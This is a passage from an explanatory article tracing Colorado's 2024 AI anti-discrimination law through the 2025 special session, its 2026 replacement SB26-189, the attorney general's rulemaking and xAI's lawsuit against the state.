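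Rodriguez and Titone brought SB25B-004, which they called the AI Sunshine Act. It would have replaced the 2024 law with a shorter list of duties. People would learn when and how an algorithm affected an important decision about them, and could correct wrong data. Developers would have to warn deployers about legal risks and supply the information deployers needed for their notices. According to ACLU of Colorado, developers would also share responsibility when a system led to a violation of existing law, unless they could show that the deployer had misused the system.

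This bill had far more support than the one in May. At its first hearing, 26 witnesses supported it, 14 asked for amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral, based on a count from the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). Most of the supporters came from labor, disability, consumer and civil rights groups. Even so, the committee passed it only 4-3.

On 22 August, Lindstedt and Carter gave up on new rules and changed their bill so that it only delayed the act until October 2026. Lindstedt asked for time to do the work "responsibly during the next session," because that was difficult in a special session. Carter, who also sat on the Aurora school board, said the city's schools expected to spend $1.5 million to comply and that an October date would let them prepare over the summer.

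Titone proposed an amendment to set the law's implementation date at May 2026, but the House Appropriations Committee rejected it 3-8. Wilson (2025) reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* that her date still left the rest of the year and a regular session for talks. Titone did not think anyone needed extra months for rulemaking. She said that in a negotiation, "if you give someone too much slack, they leave the room," and then they "cut the rope and run away."

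Titone's date was better for bargaining than for compliance. The 2026 session would run until about mid-May, so a school or bank could have had only days between learning the final rules and having to follow them. Carter's request for the summer was reasonable, but Titone worried that if the session ended with the law still months from taking effect, companies could hold out for another delay.

### The fight over liability

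Over the weekend the negotiators came close to a deal. Rodriguez dropped a requirement that deployers give rejected people the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. People could instead ask for a general description and the most influential characteristics. On Sunday night leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of an agreement. By Monday morning the agreement was failing, mainly over who would pay when an AI system discriminated.

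The sponsors wanted "joint and several liability," which lets an injured person collect the full damages from any one of the parties responsible. If the 58-year-old applicant proved that her rejection broke discrimination law, she could recover everything from either the employer or the company that made the résumé scorer. Whichever paid could then ask the other for its share, and a court would decide the percentages.

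The original bill protected a developer that had taken all reasonable steps against misuse and could not have foreseen it. The amendment that Rodriguez introduced on Sunday dropped that protection. As The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* sets out, a developer would be liable along with the deployer if any one of three things was true:

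- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably have anticipated.
- The deployer's own data and independent judgment had not materially altered the output.

The clause was broad because meeting any one condition was enough. For example, an employer might use a résumé scorer exactly as advertised but feed it years of biased hiring records. The developer would meet the first condition and could have to pay the full amount owed, although it could then try to recover the employer's share.

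Industry groups argued that developers do not make hiring decisions and often cannot see enough of a customer's data to know whether a decision is illegal. They added that employers might become careless if a software vendor shared the blame. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified that developers and deployers each wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled. Amy Bhikha, of the governor's technology office, also warned that the provision could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if a vendor misused a system.

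Rodriguez worried about the reverse case, in which a deployer gets sued for bias that was already in the product. At the hearing he asked Adams Price, board chair of the Colorado Technology Association, whether a developer should be liable if its system caused harm when a customer used it unmodified and as intended. "Someone should have liability," Price answered. "I don't think both should have liability." Even in that case, he did not want developers to share liability, because they have no relationship with the consumer.

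That December, Titone explained that a deployer who follows the instructions should be able to pass the blame to the developer. Her principle fits Rodriguez's example well, since the developer can test the software before selling it. Weiser had made a related argument in May that enforcement should concentrate on developers, though he was talking about assessments, not damages. But the amendment went further than Titone's principle, since its first condition could apply even when the customer's data had caused the bias. A narrower clause, covering only unmodified systems used as instructed, would have matched what she said and removed some of the industry's better objections. Judging by Price's answer, his association would probably have fought that version too.

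### The delay passes

Rodriguez removed the liability amendment to keep negotiating, but by Monday afternoon he had given up. He stripped SB25B-004 of everything except a new start date, 30 June 2026. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone," he told the Senate. He blamed large technology companies, saying that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together and "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability."

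Titone took her name off the bill that night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she said in KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). The length of the delay is unlikely to have been her main objection, because the new date was only weeks later than the May date she had proposed on Friday. She told the House Appropriations Committee that she had wanted to give people a way "to fight back against the big tech companies," according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. But companies, she said, "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make."

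Her account leaves out the public bodies that also wanted more time. Groups representing school boards and school executives welcomed the delay because they could not afford to comply by February. In Governing's *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025), Titone said that another major sticking point was which automated decision-making systems the law should cover. The task force had left that question open in February, and a deal on liability alone would not have resolved it.

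The special session gave some support to both sides of the argument about deadlines. Senator Jeff Bridges said he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years, which is roughly what Titone would have predicted with February approaching. But he drew the opposite conclusion from Titone and voted for more time. Baisley's repeal bill lost 2-3 in committee, so the legislature was not ready to repeal the law in August. It did so in 2026, but replaced the law with a weaker one.

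On 26 August the House backed a delay until October, then accepted a delay until 30 June and passed the bill 48-14, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). Titone urged her colleagues to vote no. Twelve of the 14 who did were Democrats, The Colorado Sun reported. Polis signed the bill two days later.

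## What replaced the law in 2026, and were the promises kept?

Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, repealed the 2024 law 47 days before it was due to start. The new act governs "automated decision-making technology" and takes effect on 1 January 2027. People still get a notice and a way to contest a decision, but companies no longer have to look for discrimination in advance. Of the five changes that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised in June 2024, the act partly delivers three and drops two.

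### The working group

After the special session failed, Polis moved the negotiation out of the legislature. Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) reports that he convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group in October 2025 on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Its members came from industry, consumer groups, hospitals and school districts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

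The working group met behind closed doors. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups, and that most of the work went into liability, appeals and several definitions. Critics meanwhile blamed the 2024 law, which had never applied to anyone, for Palantir's decision in February to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

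On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a framework. Because the talks were private, it is hard to know who gave up what. The business side got what it wanted on liability, since the framework divided fault between developers and deployers instead of imposing joint and several liability. Loren Furman, who runs the Colorado Chamber and sat on the group, was particularly pleased with that and with the bar on new private lawsuits. But the final act gives companies only 60 days to fix a violation, down from 90 in the framework.

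### Passage, and Titone's vote

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the bill on 1 May, with Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon as its prime sponsors in the House. Its hearing four days later was friendlier than those for either of Rodriguez's 2025 bills. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists twelve witnesses in support, ten seeking amendments, one neutral and none opposed. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, who had opposed the May 2025 revision, was among the supporters. Furman asked for amendments despite the unanimous framework, and so did Consumer Reports and Towards Justice.

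The Senate passed the bill 34-1 on 7 May and the House passed it 57-6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Titone was not a prime sponsor this time, but the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) names her as a sponsor directly after Duran and Bacon. The bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed her while the bill was still in the Senate, so she had signed on before the House took it up. Another tracker, FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records her among the 57 yes votes.

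She does not seem to have explained that vote outside the chamber. The Colorado House Democrats' news release on the bill's passage, *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), quotes only Duran and Bacon. Her vote fits what she said in 2025. In August of that year, she took her name off a bill that only moved the start date. SB26-189 moved the date by another six months but also included a revised law, though a weaker one than she had sponsored. Lindstedt, Carter and Baisley, who had pushed for delay or repeal in 2025, also sponsored SB26-189.

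### What went and what stayed

The 2026 act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy nonprofit, pointed out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act also has no definition of algorithmic discrimination and leaves discrimination to existing law, which resolves Polis's complaint that the 2024 law created liability "regardless of intent." Rodriguez accurately called it "more of a notice bill" in KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026).

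Developers must still give deployers documents about a product's intended uses, its training data and its "known" limitations and risks. But the act doesn't require developers to test for those risks, so a company that has never checked its résumé scorer for age bias has no known age bias to disclose. The 2024 law made it harder for developers to defend not knowing, because they had to describe how they had tested for discrimination.

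The act also has wide exceptions. Health-care providers in Colorado are mostly exempt except as employers, though they must give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions about financial assistance. Insurers already covered by the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant. Lenders can rely on the notices required by federal credit law if these also include the information the act requires, and schools can use their existing student-record procedures. The act doesn't cover fraud prevention, so a bank can block a suspicious card payment without sending the notice that the Colorado Bankers Association feared in 2025.

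### The rejected applicant in 2027

Suppose the 58-year-old woman applies to the same Denver company in February 2027. The new law covers the résumé scorer because it "materially influences" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants. The employer must tell her that it uses such a tool, but a prominent notice near the online application is enough.

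Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain her rights. If she asks for more, she can learn the product's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The 2024 law would also have entitled her to the main reasons for the rejection. Bacon said in the House release that people in this position "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision," but the act does not expressly give them that right.

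She can correct wrong employment dates, but not the score itself. She can also ask for human review, which the act defines more precisely than the 2024 law did. The reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not default to the software's output. However, the employer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," whereas the 2024 law required it if technically feasible. Reading one résumé costs very little, but if several hundred of the 850 applicants whose résumés nobody opened asked for a review, the company might argue that it could not afford them all.

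Michelle Dally, a lawyer and veterinarian, told the Senate committee a similar story. At 60 she applied for jobs in scientific writing and got no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience and the wrong range of degrees. In The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026), she calls the bill "not ideal" but says it would have made a difference for her because she could have asked for a human review. Dally had no better source than the coach, whose explanation doesn't prove what the software did. Under the act, the employers would have had to tell her whether software played a part.

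If the applicant sues under state discrimination law, the court will divide fault between the employer and the developer. The developer is liable only if the employer used the product as the developer intended or marketed it, and the product materially influenced the decision. This is close to Titone's position in December 2025, though she might have shifted all of the blame to the developer. The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large software vendor cannot use its standard contract to shift its share to a small employer.

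### The five promises against the text

| Promise of June 2024 | What the act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI to high-risk systems, in line with other technology-heavy states | Covers tools that process personal data and materially influence a consequential decision; excludes calculators, spam filters and many chatbots; reaches further than California's rules | Partly kept |
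| Focus on developers and spare smaller companies that use AI in software they buy | Developers supply documents; deployers of every size handle notices, explanations, corrections and human review | Dropped |
| Replace proactive disclosure with investigations after the fact | Ends impact assessments, public statements and reports to the state; keeps notices to consumers | Partly kept |
| Direct appeals to the attorney general, with complaints also open to the Civil Rights Commission | Appeals go to the deployer; the attorney general alone enforces the act; existing discrimination remedies continue | Dropped |
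| Consider other help for innovation, especially for early-stage companies | Until 2030, a 60-day chance to fix most violations, for companies of every size | Partly kept |

California defines covered tools more narrowly than Colorado. Its rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's also cover a tool that assists a person and affects the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The Denver résumé scorer might fall outside California's rules if recruiters could override it and actually considered other information, but it would still fall under Colorado's.

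The 2026 act reduced the duties of both developers and deployers rather than moving them from deployers to developers, and deployers have most of those that remain. That was probably unavoidable once the act became a notice bill, because a developer has no contact with the people its customers reject. Small deployers gained the least, since the 2024 law already exempted many of them from the risk program and the impact assessment, and their duties to applicants will stay roughly the same. SB26-189 has no exemption by size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. It also applies to nonprofits and omits the exemption for young companies that Weiser proposed in 2025.

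The promise to send appeals to the attorney general was not kept either. The applicant asks the employer to reconsider, much as she would have under the 2024 law. If the employer ignores her, she can complain to Weiser's office, but the office enforces the act's procedures and does not decide whether she should have had an interview. Dropping the promise therefore helped her. Matt Scherer had warned in 2024 that the officials' changes would "completely neuter" the law. He was close to right about preventing discrimination, but the notices and the appeal to the employer survived.

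### Verdicts on the replacement

Polis had signed the 2024 law without a ceremony, but he signed its replacement, SB26-189, with disability advocates and representatives of technology companies and the ACLU of Colorado beside him. It was one of the first two bills he signed after the 2026 session. In The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026), he calls it "a model for the rest of the country" and predicts that replacing the old law will boost innovation. The old law had never applied, so any boost would have to come from ending the uncertainty about it.

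Rodriguez was less enthusiastic. "Everybody lost and everybody won," he said in The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), adding that he would have liked more consumer protection. At the signing, he told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the 2024 law.

Morris Saunders called the act "meaningful progress" and more workable for startups and small businesses. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called it "a good first step" and welcomed the path to holding developers accountable for discrimination. Her coalition had lost the fight over joint liability, but developers can no longer leave all the liability to their customers. EPIC was more critical, objecting to the loss of the safety and testing requirements and to the number of exempt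 industries.

Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes because "some regulation is better than none." He told the House that the people of Colorado "deserve much stronger protection," and accused politicians around the country of avoiding AI regulation for fear of technology donors. He also objected that even the companies that build and use these systems sometimes don't know how they work. The act's disclosure of "known" risks does little to solve that problem.

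Mabrey wants people to be able to sue companies themselves, and the act's budget gives some support to his position. It provides $46,190 for the Department of Law in the 2026-27 fiscal year and assumes the department needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time position. The act will be in force for only half of that year, and without impact assessments the department will have less paperwork to check. Still, less than half a position is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending and housing statewide.

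### The rules and the xAI lawsuit

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision and how correction and human review will work. Weiser's office filed its draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. Weiser's office issued a revised draft on 6 October.

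The main dispute is over when software "materially influences" a decision. Under the revised draft, the state would presume that it did if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who reads a whole résumé and independently agrees with the score would trigger the presumption. That is a fair criticism of the presumption, but the employer could rebut it by showing that a person had independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, an applicant or a regulator would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

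The draft would also treat a person's final score as personal data that she can request, a right the act does not plainly give the rejected applicant. Crenshaw warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model operates. At the hearing, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams argued, by contrast, that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. EPIC published her remarks two days later.

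Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries also asked for more time. The U.S. Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this policy would not bind the office later. There was no report of final rules by early December 2026.

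A federal court order may still give companies some of that time. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser to block the 2024 law. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). xAI argued that the law violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees. It objected especially to an exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that SB26-189 leaves out that exemption, so xAI will need to rewrite much of its case to continue.

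On 27 April, at the parties' request, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case and enforcement without ruling on any of xAI's claims. His order covers the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the 2026 legislative session, which includes SB26-189. It bars the attorney general from opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law that xAI has said it will request.

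xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to make that request, and the docket showed no such motion as of 16 November. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, its deadline will be 28 January 2027. Unless the order changes, the Denver employer will owe its applicants notices from 1 January, but the state will not be able to penalize it for failing to send them until some time after the court has ruled.
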